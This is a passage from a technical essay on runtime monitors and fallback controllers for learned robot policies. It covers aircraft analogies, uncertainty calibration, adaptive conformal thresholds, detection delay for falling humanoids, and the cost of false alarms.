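A few aircraft have flown with a learning or learned controller inside such limits. In the 2000s, NASA tested a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls in flight. To imitate damage, engineers used software to freeze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, and the network tried to restore normal handling. The pilot could switch back to the conventional controls at any time.

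In NASA's results from 2007, the network generally improved the pitch response when the tail surface was frozen, but it also tended to cause roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's delayed responses reinforce each other. So adaptation can introduce a new problem while correcting the one it was designed for, even when engineers chose the fault themselves. The conventional controls were a strong fallback because the damage was only simulated and the engineers could unfreeze the tail. A quadruped with a worn knee would still have that damage after switching controllers.

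The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that experimental software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, policies trained with machine learning flew it in 21 test flights, including close-range mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. The learned software operated inside preset limits, and two safety pilots on board could disable it. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, says the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights.

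That is an impressive demonstration of learned control, but it provides little evidence about the safeguards, because the backup was not needed and so was not tested. With only 21 flights, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13% per flight (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval) even if none of them had involved a takeover. The developers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system.

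### Where the comparison fails

Robot designers can follow aircraft practice by matching each fallback to the information that remains. A quadruped might normally walk using cameras, joint sensors and a tilt sensor. If the cameras show flat ground but the feet keep landing too low, it could switch to a slower controller that ignores the cameras. If the joint sensors failed too, it could let its legs sink under passive damping, which requires no measurements. These three modes would be the robot's versions of normal, alternate and direct law, and designers would not have to list the reasons a camera might be wrong.

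Switching to a backup controller when a learned policy leaves its training conditions copies only part of what makes aircraft safe. Engineers describe an airliner's flight envelope with a few physical quantities, such as speed, altitude, load factor and angle of attack, and they measure its edges in wind tunnels and on test flights. They know the angle at which a particular wing stalls, but nobody has a comparable number for a policy that folds towels. A single observation can contain thousands of numbers, and you can't tell from any one of them whether a crumpled towel lies inside the policy's envelope.

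To set its limits, Airbus can calculate how an A330 will respond to its elevator, and regulators check the evidence before the aircraft carries passengers. A quadruped's recovery is harder to predict because it depends on the friction under each foot, which the robot can't measure before it steps. The Airbus computers also use different hardware and software so that one design error is less likely to disable them all, while a robot may run its policy and monitor on the same processor.

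Airliners can also fall back on their pilots, and few robots have an equivalent. On Qantas 72, the pilots dealt with failure messages that were mostly false, judged that the aircraft might pitch down again and diverted to the nearest suitable airport, which no recovery policy could do. A slipping quadruped may have less than a second to act, whereas pilots at cruising altitude usually have minutes, although that was not enough on Air France 447.

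The most important difference between an aircraft and a robot with a learned policy is that the aircraft can compare three measurements of the same quantity. A robot arm can wipe a spill with the wrong towel even when its sensors are all accurate and agree, because the policy maps their readings to the wrong action. The robot has no second measurement of whether the towel will work. The closest substitute is an estimate of the policy's uncertainty, which usually comes from the same training data as the action it is supposed to check.

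## Whether uncertainty estimates hold up when conditions shift

A policy's uncertainty estimate can replace the missing second measurement only if it rises as the policy becomes less competent. Monitors that score disagreement between networks or the spread among plans depend on this. Engineers who monitor a robot's dynamics are more sceptical, because a model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

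### Calibration

A confidence estimate is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that about 90% of the runs with a predicted 90% chance of success do succeed. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* predictions into groups *B* of similar confidence, then average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

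ECE = Σ (|*B*|/*N*) × |accuracy(*B*) − confidence(*B*)|

Suppose a monitor predicts a 90% chance of success for 60 of 100 runs and 60% for the other 40. If the robot succeeds in 54 of the first group and 24 of the second, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Then someone knocks the camera out of position. The monitor's predictions stay the same, but the robot now succeeds in only 30 runs of the first group and 12 of the second. The gaps between predicted and actual success rates are 40 and 30 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.36.

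An estimate can have a low ECE and still not be useful. After the knock, a monitor that predicted a 42% chance of success for every run would have an ECE of zero, since 42 of the 100 runs succeed, but its predictions wouldn't help anyone decide which runs to stop. A monitor's scores have to separate failing runs from successful ones, and they have to stay at the same general level for the threshold to keep working. A change in conditions can weaken that separation or shift the general level of the scores.

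### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared methods of estimating uncertainty on classifiers of images, text and online advertisements. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew.

Under strong distortion, ensembles of ten networks were the best calibrated. Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its answers vary, also tended to do better than temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the network's output scores by a constant tuned on familiar data. It worked well for small shifts, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose considerably as the shift grew. It was still better than leaving the network's confidence unadjusted.

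The ranking of methods depended on the data. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a distribution for each weight was the least accurate on normal images but by far the best under large shifts. Most methods also gave confident answers about images that contained no digits.

These were classifiers, whose task ends after one prediction. A robot's mistake changes what its cameras show next, so a policy's uncertainty might grow during a run even if it was low at the start.

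### How confidence outlasts competence

Ordinary training does nothing to lower a network's confidence far from its data. Suppose a classifier learns to tell mugs about 8 cm wide from bowls about 14 cm wide, using a score that rises by 1 for each centimetre above 11 cm. The usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), gives a 14 cm bowl a 95% probability of being a bowl. It gives a 40 cm washing-up tub a probability of almost 100%, although the training data included nothing like it.

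Variation among a policy's plans can also mislead, since it may only reflect different ways of demonstrating the task. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more demonstrations won't remove it. A monitor for unfamiliar conditions needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data and shrinks as engineers add more.

Ensembles are meant to measure the second kind, but their members can share a mistake. If every demonstration shows a cup with its handle on the right, one network might learn to find the handle while another learns to reach to the right of the cup. They would then disagree when the handle is on the left. But reaching to the right is the simpler rule, and all the networks may learn it, in which case they would agree closely on the wrong place to reach. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action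 Policies*, note that ensemble members often converge on similar functions. UNISafe's networks also agreed on a wrong prediction when a simulated car entered a slippery zone.

Some changes don't affect the monitor's inputs at first. In *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed how a simulated arm responded to commands. Tripling the stiffness of its controller reduced a policy's success rate from 98% to 15%, and a 30-newton load on the arm reduced it to 9%. The first camera image was identical in each case, so no score computed from it could have changed. The difference becomes observable only once the arm moves, after the policy has chosen its first chunk of actions.

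Liu and colleagues run a short test of the arm before each task instead of estimating the policy's uncertainty. The arm pushes along or around one axis at a time, two steps forward and two steps back, for 30 steps in total. A changed gain makes the response larger or smaller, a delay shifts it in time, and a constant outside force leaves the arm displaced even though the commands add up to zero. The system uses the measured response to correct the policy's commands during the task. Averaged over changes in stiffness, load and delay, the success rate rose from 61.0% to 89.7% with one policy and from 63.5% to 89.0% with another. The method assumes that the change stays constant during the task, so it would miss a motor that weakens halfway through.

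A change in the policy's inputs can also be lost from the features that the monitor uses. Keller and colleagues added a 3 cm error to the reported position of a simulated gripper. A score based only on the robot's state separated the altered observations from normal ones perfectly. A score based on a summary of all the inputs had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, and disagreement between two policies reached only 0.62. Eight of the 2,888 numbers in the summary described the robot's state, and compressing all 2,888 to 512 may have hidden the error.

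### Disagreement between two robot policies

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, adapt the ensemble to policies that refine noise into a plan. At each refinement step, the policy computes a velocity, meaning the direction and speed in which to change the unfinished plan. A second network, fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model, computes its own velocity for the same unfinished plan. The score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), adds up the differences:

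VFD = (1/*N*) Σ [*s*/(1 − *s*)] ‖*v*₁(*x*, *s*) − *v*₂(*x*, *s*)‖²

Here *x* is the unfinished plan, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two velocities, and *s* rises in *N* steps from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for a finished plan. The factor *s*/(1 − *s*) is 1 at *s* = 0.5 and 9 at *s* = 0.9, so disagreements about nearly finished plans count most. Römer and colleagues prove that with this weighting, an idealized version of the score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

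VFD was tested with the policy SmolVLA on ten long simulated tasks, using LIBERO-Plus to disturb them. For each task, the threshold was set at the 90th percentile of the highest scores from each of 20 successful undisturbed runs. The false-alarm rate should therefore be between 10% and 14% if new runs resemble those 20. The policy succeeded in 79% of undisturbed runs. The table gives the policy's success rate under each disturbance, followed by the detection and false-alarm rates of three monitors.

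| Disturbance | Policy success | VFD | logpZO | Action-chunk entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera | 34% | 90% / 46% | 99% / 68% | 73% / 26% |
| Sensor noise | 37% | 94% / 34% | 100% / 69% | 81% / 33% |
| Robot's starting pose | 39% | 91% / 35% | 99% / 51% | 72% / 20% |
| Background | 55% | 94% / 40% | 99% / 67% | 76% / 27% |
| Lighting | 60% | 94% / 34% | 100% / 73% | 84% / 32% |
| Object layout | 64% | 86% / 23% | 98% / 50% | 65% / 16% |
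| Instruction wording | 6% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The results support the idea that disagreement reflects competence as well as novelty. logpZO, which measures only how unfamiliar an observation is, flagged nearly every failure but also most of the successes. VFD caught almost as many failures with about half as many false alarms. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.79 over the six disturbances it was tested on, compared with 0.75 for entropy and 0.68 for logpZO. Entropy did slightly better than VFD when the camera was moved.

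All three monitors exceeded the intended false-alarm rate under every disturbance. VFD's score rose high enough to trigger an interruption in 34% of successful runs on average.

Römer and colleagues left altered instructions, the most damaging change, out of the comparison because the policy almost always failed under them, which left too few successes for a balanced test. In a separate experiment, they reworded instructions in increasingly drastic steps, and VFD tracked the decline in success better than the other scores. This suggests that VFD would have responded to the altered instructions, but it doesn't show how many failures VFD would have caught at a fixed threshold.

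VFD was much less useful when the policy was bad at a familiar task. In a simulation of pushing a T-shaped object, conditions matched training, but the policy succeeded in only 20% of runs. VFD caught 38% of the failures and had a balanced accuracy of 0.64, while the other monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Two networks trained on the same 50 demonstrations can make the same mistakes, which may be why VFD missed most of the failures.

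On a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background, VFD caught 60% of failures and interrupted 13% of successful runs, while logpZO caught 90% and interrupted 51%. Their balanced accuracies were close, at 0.73 and 0.70. When the task was putting a Lego brick in a drawer, VFD caught only 30% of failures, and logpZO was clearly better.

### An independent check

Keller and colleagues trained their own policies and reproduced VFD's main calibration result, that tasks with higher uncertainty have lower success rates. The rank correlation was 0.75, where 1 means that success always falls as uncertainty rises. But the number of training demonstrations for each task predicted success at least as well, with a correlation of 0.82. Before the researchers added demonstrations, the policies almost always failed at the seven tasks that had none and usually succeeded at the three that had some. A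 score could therefore do well on this test just by separating tasks with demonstrations from tasks without them.

Ranking runs of the same task was much harder. After ten rounds of extra training, VFD predicted failure from the first observation with an AUROC of 0.55, and the best-performing score reached 0.61. Chance partly explains this, since about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting scene, which no score computed from that scene could predict.

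The best score was one that Keller and colleagues developed to avoid the need for a second policy. It compares the policy's internal features with those from its training demonstrations. With a single stored observation, the uncertainty is roughly

*u* = 1 − *k*²

where *k* is the similarity between the new observation and the stored one, from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. The full method also accounts for similarities among the stored observations. Because it measures distance from the data directly, it doesn't require networks to disagree, but it still fails if the features hide the change.

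When the researchers altered images and instructions within each task, VFD's AUROC rose to 0.75 and the feature-based score's rose to 0.79. The alterations that the scores detected most easily also tended to reduce success most, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But some changes that the feature-based score detected almost perfectly reduced success by fewer than 20 percentage points, while some scene changes that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40. The experiments used one policy architecture in simulation, and they didn't test alarms during a run because the scores came from the starting scene.

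These results also show why scatter among one policy's plans can look like epistemic uncertainty. Before the extra training, action-chunk entropy tended to be higher on tasks with fewer demonstrations (rank correlation 0.64). Once every task had some demonstrations, its correlation dropped to 0.21, while VFD's was 0.82.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrates a policy's predicted chance of success throughout a run. It uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards the actual outcome. If confidence is 80% before a cup slips and 50% afterwards, training lowers the earlier estimate. With this method, even the probabilities a policy assigns to its individual actions gave competitive uncertainty estimates, contrary to recent findings with other calibration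 techniques. But the training relies on past outcomes, so the estimates may become wrong when the robot starts to fail in conditions where it used to succeed.

### Exchangeability

Conformal prediction doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because it only compares a new score with earlier ones. However, it assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely, and the 5% bound from 19 runs depended on this assumption. Independent runs under constant conditions are exchangeable, but if the camera is displaced after the first 19 runs, the 20th is not exchangeable with them.

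Suppose the highest score in a successful run is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The largest of 19 such scores is 0.95 on average, and using 0.95 as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then a new lamp adds 0.3 to every score without affecting the robot's success. Any successful run that would have scored above 0.65 under the old lamp now exceeds the threshold, so the false-alarm rate rises to 35%.

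A shift that lowers scores is more dangerous than one that raises them, because it causes no false alarms to alert the engineers. If the lamp lowered scores by 0.3, a failing run that would have scored 1.2 would score only 0.9 and go undetected.

Statisticians have developed versions of conformal prediction for particular kinds of shift, and *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) surveys several. One version assumes that some inputs become more or less common while their relation to the outcome stays the same. Another assumes that some outcomes become more or less common while the inputs that accompany each outcome stay the same. A third covers the worst case within a set of shifts that the engineer specifies. Each helps if its assumption is right, but engineers have little basis for choosing one when a robot meets an unforeseen fault.

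### Thresholds that adapt

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid that choice by adjusting the method as results arrive. Applied to false alarms, their approach replaces the fixed target *δ* with a working rate *δ*(*t*), which determines the next threshold. After each successful run, the monitor updates it:

*δ*(*t*+1) = *δ*(*t*) + *γ*[*δ* − *e*(*t*)]

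where *e*(*t*) is 1 if there was a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.02, a false alarm lowers the working rate by 1.8 percentage points, which raises the threshold. A successful run without an alarm increases the working rate by 0.2 points. One false alarm therefore balances nine quiet runs, which is how the long-run rate approaches 10% however conditions change.

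The guarantee holds only over the long run, which is a serious limitation. The working rate stays roughly between 0 and 1, so after *T* successful runs the observed false-alarm rate can differ from the target by up to about 1/(*γT*). With *γ* = 0.02, that is 50 percentage points after 100 runs and 5 points after 1,000. A faster adjustment (a larger *γ*) would tighten the bound but make the threshold swing more after each alarm. The guarantee does not cover the first run after a knee motor fails at either speed.

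The method also needs feedback that a deployed robot may not get. If a fallback controller takes over after an alarm, nobody can tell whether the policy would have succeeded and the alarm was false. Cao and Bansal's safety filter uses prediction errors as feedback instead, but these can stay small while a task fails.

Raising a monitor's threshold in response to false alarms can make it less sensitive just as failures become more common. If a displaced camera causes more failures and also raises the scores of successful runs, those runs trigger false alarms, which raise the threshold. More failures may then go undetected. An engineer could instead adjust the threshold in response to missed failures, but only after the robot has failed.

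### Evidence that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would measure uncertainty and success separately as conditions gradually worsen. Researchers would fix the score and its threshold, then have another team choose the disturbances. These should include visible but harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth, and harmful changes that don't appear in the first image, such as a stiffer controller. Römer and colleagues tested no harmful changes of this hidden kind, and Liu and colleagues aimed to correct them, not to test whether uncertainty scores detect them.

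Each level of disturbance would need many runs from the same starting scenes, because a single failure may be bad luck. Reliably distinguishing a 79% success rate from a 64% one takes about 140 runs per condition. The researchers should compare the score with a simple count of demonstrations and with a timer, and report detection rates even where the policy nearly always fails. If uncertainty rose whenever the success rate fell, on real robots and under kinds of disturbance the developers hadn't tried, that would be good evidence for relying on it. If uncertainty stayed low while a heavy load or a weak motor ruined the task, engineers would also need to monitor the robot's motion.

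## Whether the alarm leaves enough time to act

A monitor of the robot's motion can detect a fault only after the fault has disturbed that motion, and by then the robot may already be falling. A fallback can prevent the failure only if it acts before the robot leaves the recoverable set, so several delays have to fit into the time that remains:

*T*(sensing) + *T*(window) + *T*(decision) + *T*(handover) + *T*(actuation) < *T*(remaining)

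Sensing is the time a measurement takes to reach the computer. The window is the time the monitor needs to collect enough evidence to cross its threshold, and the decision is the computation that follows. Handover is the switch to the fallback, and actuation is the time the motors need to produce enough force or move a foot into place. The remaining time runs from when the fault begins to the last moment the fallback could still succeed, so it depends on both.

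### A standing humanoid

Engineers often model a standing humanoid as an inverted pendulum, a mass balanced on top of a weightless leg. Suppose the mass is 0.9 m above the floor. The feet push on the ground at one effective point, the centre of pressure, and the ankles can move this point by up to 10 cm. Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, a paper on humanoids that carry heavy loads, start from the equation

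*c*″ = *ω*²(*c* − *p*), with *ω* = √(*g*/*z*)

Here *c* is the horizontal position of the mass, *c*″ its acceleration, *p* the centre of pressure, *g* gravity and *z* the height. At 0.9 m, *ω* is 3.3 per second. The further the body is from its point of support, the faster it accelerates away. Since a moving body is harder to stop than a still one, engineers combine its position with its velocity *v* in the capture point:

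*ξ* = *c* + *v*/*ω*

If the feet push at exactly this point, the body comes to rest above it. If they keep pushing somewhere else, the balance error *ξ* − *p* grows as exp(3.3*t*) and doubles every 0.21 seconds. As *Instantaneous Capture Input for Balancing the Variable Height Inverted Pendulum* (2021) explains, a robot that doesn't step can recover only while the capture point is inside the area its feet support. If the policy fails to respond to an initial error of *e* centimetres, the robot has

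*T*(remaining) = ln(10/*e*)/3.3

seconds left. An error of 2 cm could mean that the body is standing still 2 cm too far forward, or that it is in the right place but drifting forward at 6.6 cm/s. Either way, it leaves 0.49 seconds. The table compares a monitor that needs 0.4 seconds, from the first measurement to the corrective force, with one that needs 0.6 seconds because it averages its score for longer.

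| Initial error | Time remaining | Monitor needing 0.4 s | Monitor needing 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.70 s | 0.30 s to spare | 0.10 s to spare |
| 2 cm | 0.49 s | 0.09 s to spare | 0.11 s too late |
| 5 cm | 0.21 s | 0.19 s too late | 0.39 s too late |

With the faster monitor, the humanoid can recover from errors of up to 2.7 cm. The slower monitor takes 0.2 seconds longer, which roughly halves that limit to 1.4 cm. With a delay of 3 seconds, like that of the monitor Marco and colleagues tested, the humanoid could recover only from errors below about 0.005 mm.

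These times assume that the failing policy leaves the centre of pressure where it was. A policy that responds wrongly leaves the robot less time. If it moves the centre of pressure 10 cm backwards when the error is 2 cm forwards, the robot has only 0.15 seconds.

Taking a step extends the area of support, but it takes time. Suppose the robot can reach 40 cm ahead by stepping and needs 0.4 seconds to swing its leg. An error of 2 cm grows to 40 cm in 0.91 seconds, so the robot has to start the step within 0.51 seconds, hardly later than the deadline for using its ankles. If the swing took 0.25 seconds, the robot could wait 0.66 seconds. *Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs* (2016) likewise concludes that stronger motors and longer steps let a robot recover from more states.

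Good controllers recover from large errors by stepping. Dang and colleagues pushed a simulated Unitree G1 for one second at a time, and their best controller withstood pushes of up to 130 newtons from every direction they tested. On average, the capture point went 16 cm outside the area under the feet before the robot recovered. A monitor that triggered as soon as the capture point left that area would therefore interrupt many recoveries that would have succeeded.

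### Why fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

The slower monitor in the example averages its score over more steps because single scores are noisy. Suppose a healthy robot's score averages 1, with independent random noise at each step that has a standard deviation of 0.5. A fault raises the average to 2, and the threshold is 1.5. If the monitor checks each step separately, about 16% of healthy steps exceed the threshold. Averaging the last 9 scores divides the noise by three and reduces that share to about 0.13%. Averaging the last 25 reduces it to about one in 3.5 million.

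The average also responds more slowly, because scores from before the fault remain in the window. It reaches the threshold only when about half the scores in the window come from after the fault. At 50 steps per second, that takes 0.1 seconds with a window of 9 scores and 0.26 seconds with a window of 25.

Better statistics can reduce this delay but not eliminate it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden showed in 1971 that Page's cumulative sum comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the main term of that minimum:

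delay ≈ ln(*γ*)/*D*

The delay is measured in observations, *γ* is the average number of observations between false alarms, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the score distributions after and before the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the result to language models, explains the delay as the time needed to gather enough evidence. Each observation after the change adds *D* units of evidence on average, and the false-alarm requirement means the detector must gather ln(*γ*) units before it raises an alarm.

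For Gaussian noise, *D* is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. If a fault shifts the score by one standard deviation and the monitor runs at 50 steps per second, the minimum delay is about 0.32 seconds for one false alarm a minute, 0.48 seconds for one an hour and 0.61 seconds for one a day. These figures omit a constant that does not depend on the false-alarm requirement. Simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee show the same pattern for a related detector that limits the probability of a false alarm. Each tenfold reduction in that probability added about five observations to the delay, or 0.1 seconds at 50 steps per second.

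Reducing false alarms from one a minute to one a day means waiting 0.29 seconds longer for an alarm. That is worthwhile for an arm folding a towel, but for the standing humanoid it is more than half of the time remaining after a 2 cm error. A more informative score can help more than a different threshold. If the same fault shifted the score by two standard deviations, the minimum delay at one false alarm an hour would drop from 0.48 to 0.12 seconds. If it shifted the score by only half a standard deviation, the minimum delay would be 1.9 seconds.

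The formula also assumes that the distribution of scores after the change is known in advance. For an unanticipated fault it isn't, so a real monitor will usually take longer than the formula predicts.

### Predicting falls

The predictor that triggers SafeFall's protective policy is a small recurrent network. Fifty times a second, it reads the body's tilt and rotation and the joints' angles and speeds, and each decision takes less than half a millisecond.

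To train the network, Meng and colleagues had to decide when a stumble becomes a fall. They labelled the first two thirds of each run as safe, including wobbles from which the robot might have recovered, and the last moments before impact as falling. They excluded the ambiguous part in between from training. The table shows how the labels affected the false-alarm rate (here, the share of stable states that the network classified as falling) and the average lead time before the robot hit the ground.

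| States labelled as falling | Ambiguous states | False-alarm rate | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | Left out | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | Left out | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | Left out | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Last 0.2 s | Labelled safe | 0.35% | 0.18 s |
| Last third of the run | None | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

The paper's main result is a lead time of 0.41 seconds, although its text attributes this to the 0.1-second label. Labelling more of the fall gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Leaving out the ambiguous states gave both earlier alarms and fewer false ones, probably because the network no longer had to learn that a robot already toppling was safe. At 50 decisions per second, even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% means one wrongly flagged state every 33 seconds, if the robot's normal walking resembles the stable states in the test. In controlled pushes on the real G1,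 the predictor raised no false alarms.

SafeFall measures lead time up to the impact, which is the right deadline for a policy that only has to soften the fall. A controller that has to keep the robot upright has an earlier deadline. If the humanoid in the pendulum example topples like a rigid pole, it hits the ground roughly a second after its last chance to recover without a step. An alarm 0.41 seconds before impact would come about 0.6 seconds too late to recover with the ankles alone.

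*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) tested whether the robot recovers after the alarm. The predictor monitors Digit, a humanoid 1.6 m tall, while the robot stands still. It reads windows of 10 measurements taken at 40 per second, which cover about a quarter of a second of motion. It also estimates how long the robot has before it falls. The researchers wanted at least 0.2 seconds of lead time.

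A simulated Digit robot received 200 sudden or gradually increasing pushes to its back. On average, the alarm came 0.42 seconds after the start of a push that would topple the robot, a lead time of 1.17 seconds before the fall, with no false alarms. The recovery rate, the share of runs headed for a fall in which the alarm prevented it by switching the robot to another controller, was 97%. This rate is much more informative than the lead time because it also depends on the handover and the fallback controller.

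The reported recovery rate comes only from simulation, because the same push couldn't be repeated exactly on the real robot. In the hardware tests, the recovery controller took over after every alarm, so nobody could tell which alarms were false or how much lead time the real ones gave.

The predictor had trained only on pushes to the centre of the back. When Prabhakaran and colleagues pushed the robot at 16 places, including its front and sides, the false-alarm rate rose from zero to 8%, and to 13% for pushes from the side. Its estimates of the time left before a fall worsened more. For falls less than a second away, the average error rose from 0.01 seconds to about 0.24, more than the minimum lead time the researchers wanted. The largest error was 2.41 seconds. A controller using such estimates to choose between a step and a protective fall could easily choose wrongly.

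Further training on pushes from the side almost eliminated the false alarms, but the predictor then took 0.59 seconds to respond instead of 0.42. In the pendulum example, the balance error would grow by about three quarters in the extra time. The average lead time was still at least 1.18 seconds, so the trade was reasonable for these pushes. But the researchers didn't measure the recovery rate for the new directions, and the fallback might also have done worse there.

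### Different deadlines for different fallbacks

A robot in the middle of a flip may be unable to finish the flip but still able to land on its feet. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, therefore give a humanoid two fallbacks. The abort policy abandons the flip and tries to land upright, and the protective policy tries to keep the head and hands from hitting the ground. Their system, VAPS (Viability-Aware Policy Selection), estimates 50 times a second how likely each policy is to avoid a fall:

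*V*ᵢ(*s*) = P(no fall within the next second, if policy *i* controls the robot from state *s*)

Here policy *i* is either the flip policy or the abort policy. VAPS continues the flip while the flip policy's estimate is above 0.2. Otherwise, it switches to the abort policy if that policy's estimate is above 0.87, or to the protective policy if not. The predictors train on simulated runs of each policy, starting from the states in which that policy would take control.

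In simulated front flips on a G1 robot, the deadline for landing safely often came well after the deadline for saving the flip. At four times the training level of domain randomization, the flip policy completed only 15% of its flips. The abort policy still landed upright from 62% of the states in which it took over, and the protective policy kept the head off the ground in 96%. A single lead time for both deadlines would therefore be misleading.

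A predictor can also raise its alarm earlier if it learns to recognize danger under the current policy rather than the final moments of a fall. Ju and colleagues retrained predictors like SafeFall's on their own flips. The retrained predictors gave average lead times of 0.21 to 0.32 seconds, while VAPS, which takes this approach, gave 0.42 seconds and detected more of the falls. Labelling more of each failure as falling increased the older predictors' lead time only up to a point. Extending the label from the last half second to the last full second reduced it from 0.32 to 0.28 seconds.

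On a real LimX Oli humanoid, the predictor correctly classified all 13 side flips (eight successes and five failures), with an average lead time of 0.544 seconds. The lead time is counted to the end of a corresponding simulated failure, not to a measured impact on the real robot. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31% and the detection rate as low as 55% (limits of 95% confidence intervals).

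The researchers tested the fallbacks separately, switching to them by hand during a flip. The abort policy landed upright in 17 of 19 attempts, and the protective policy protected the head and hands in 12 of 16. In 18 trials of the complete system, the policy it selected achieved its own goal 15 times. The researchers had made the alarm more sensitive to produce more handovers, so these trials are weak evidence of how often the system would interrupt a good flip.

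A wrong estimate of the deadline can also make the robot give up too soon on avoiding a fall. In simulation, VAPS reduced head contact from 27.7% of runs to 1.6%, but the robot still fell in 26.1%. With a version that always tried to land upright after an alarm, the robot fell in 7.4% of runs and hit its head in 5.0%. The full system therefore had nearly 19 more falls per 100 runs than this version and about three fewer blows to the head. That may be worthwhile for a robot with an expensive head, but many of the falls VAPS treated as unavoidable were avoidable.

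### Fractions of an episode

Researchers who work on robot arms usually report alarm times as fractions of a run, as in the FIPER experiments. This lets them compare tasks of different lengths, but it doesn't show whether the robot still had time to act. Suppose an arm has 60 seconds to carry a glass to a shelf, and the alarm comes at 18 seconds. The run counts as 0.30 in the average whether the glass would have slipped at 25 seconds, leaving the arm 7 seconds to put it down, or had already slipped at 17.

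Slow tasks can contain fast failures. A glass that slips from a gripper 0.8 m above the floor lands 0.4 seconds later, and the arm can't do anything useful once the glass has left its grip. Other errors, such as a crooked fold in a towel, leave plenty of time to act. The time available also depends on how often the monitor checks. If an arm executes 8 actions at 10 per second before it replans, a monitor that scores only new plans can miss up to 0.8 seconds of motion between checks.

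An alarm can also come before the visible failure and still be too late. In the block-lifting run by Nakamura and colleagues, the blocks had fallen by step 28, but the last chance to save them was at step 14, as estimated by the safety filter. An alarm at step 20 would have come before the blocks had fallen but, by that estimate, too late to save them.

### Measuring the time that counts

A better test would measure the usable lead time, which runs from the moment the alarm has transferred control to the last moment the actual fallback could still succeed. In simulation, researchers can save the robot's state at every step of a failing run, start the fallback several times from each saved state, and find the latest state from which it succeeds in, say, 90% of attempts. Ju and colleagues already reload saved states under different policies to train their predictors, so the method needs no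 new tools.

The robot could also use such an estimate during operation. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes two learned estimators of whether a humanoid can still stop upright. After a stop command, the robot tries to stop only if both estimators predict that it can stay upright. Otherwise, it lets its joints yield in a damped fall. Because the estimators are learned, like the policy, they may also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

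An average lead time can hide late alarms, so researchers should report how often the alarm came early enough for the fallback to act, as a share of all failing runs, including those with no alarm. Suppose a fallback needs 0.3 seconds. A monitor that always raises its alarm 0.5 seconds before the failure would always be in time. One that raises it 0.9 seconds before the failure in half the runs and 0.1 seconds before in the other half has the same average but would be too late half the time.

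Nobody can replay a fall exactly on real hardware, but a team could put the robot on a safety line, delay the handover after each alarm by 0, 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds, chosen at random, and compare the recovery rates. If an extra 50 milliseconds sharply reduced recovery, the system would have almost no margin for a slow computer or a late sensor reading.

The fault has to stay in place while the fallback runs, because the fault can shorten the remaining time as well as trigger the alarm. If a weak ankle in the pendulum example can move the centre of pressure only 5 cm instead of 10, an error of 2 cm leaves 0.28 seconds instead of 0.49. The monitor that needed 0.4 seconds would then be too late, although it would be fast enough with a normal ankle.

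## What false alarms cost

Lowering a monitor's threshold gives earlier alarms, but the monitor will then interrupt more runs that would have succeeded. Successful runs far outnumber failures on most working robots, so even a fairly good monitor raises mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

In its headline result, FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, caught 92% of failures but also raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs. If an arm made 1,000 runs, of which 10 would fail, FIPER would raise about 9 true alarms and 347 false ones at those rates, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be true. With another setting, it caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms on 16% of successful runs. Over the same 1,000 runs, that would mean about 7 true alarms and 158 false ones, so about 4% would be true.

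For a failure rate *π*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

share of alarms that are true = *πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

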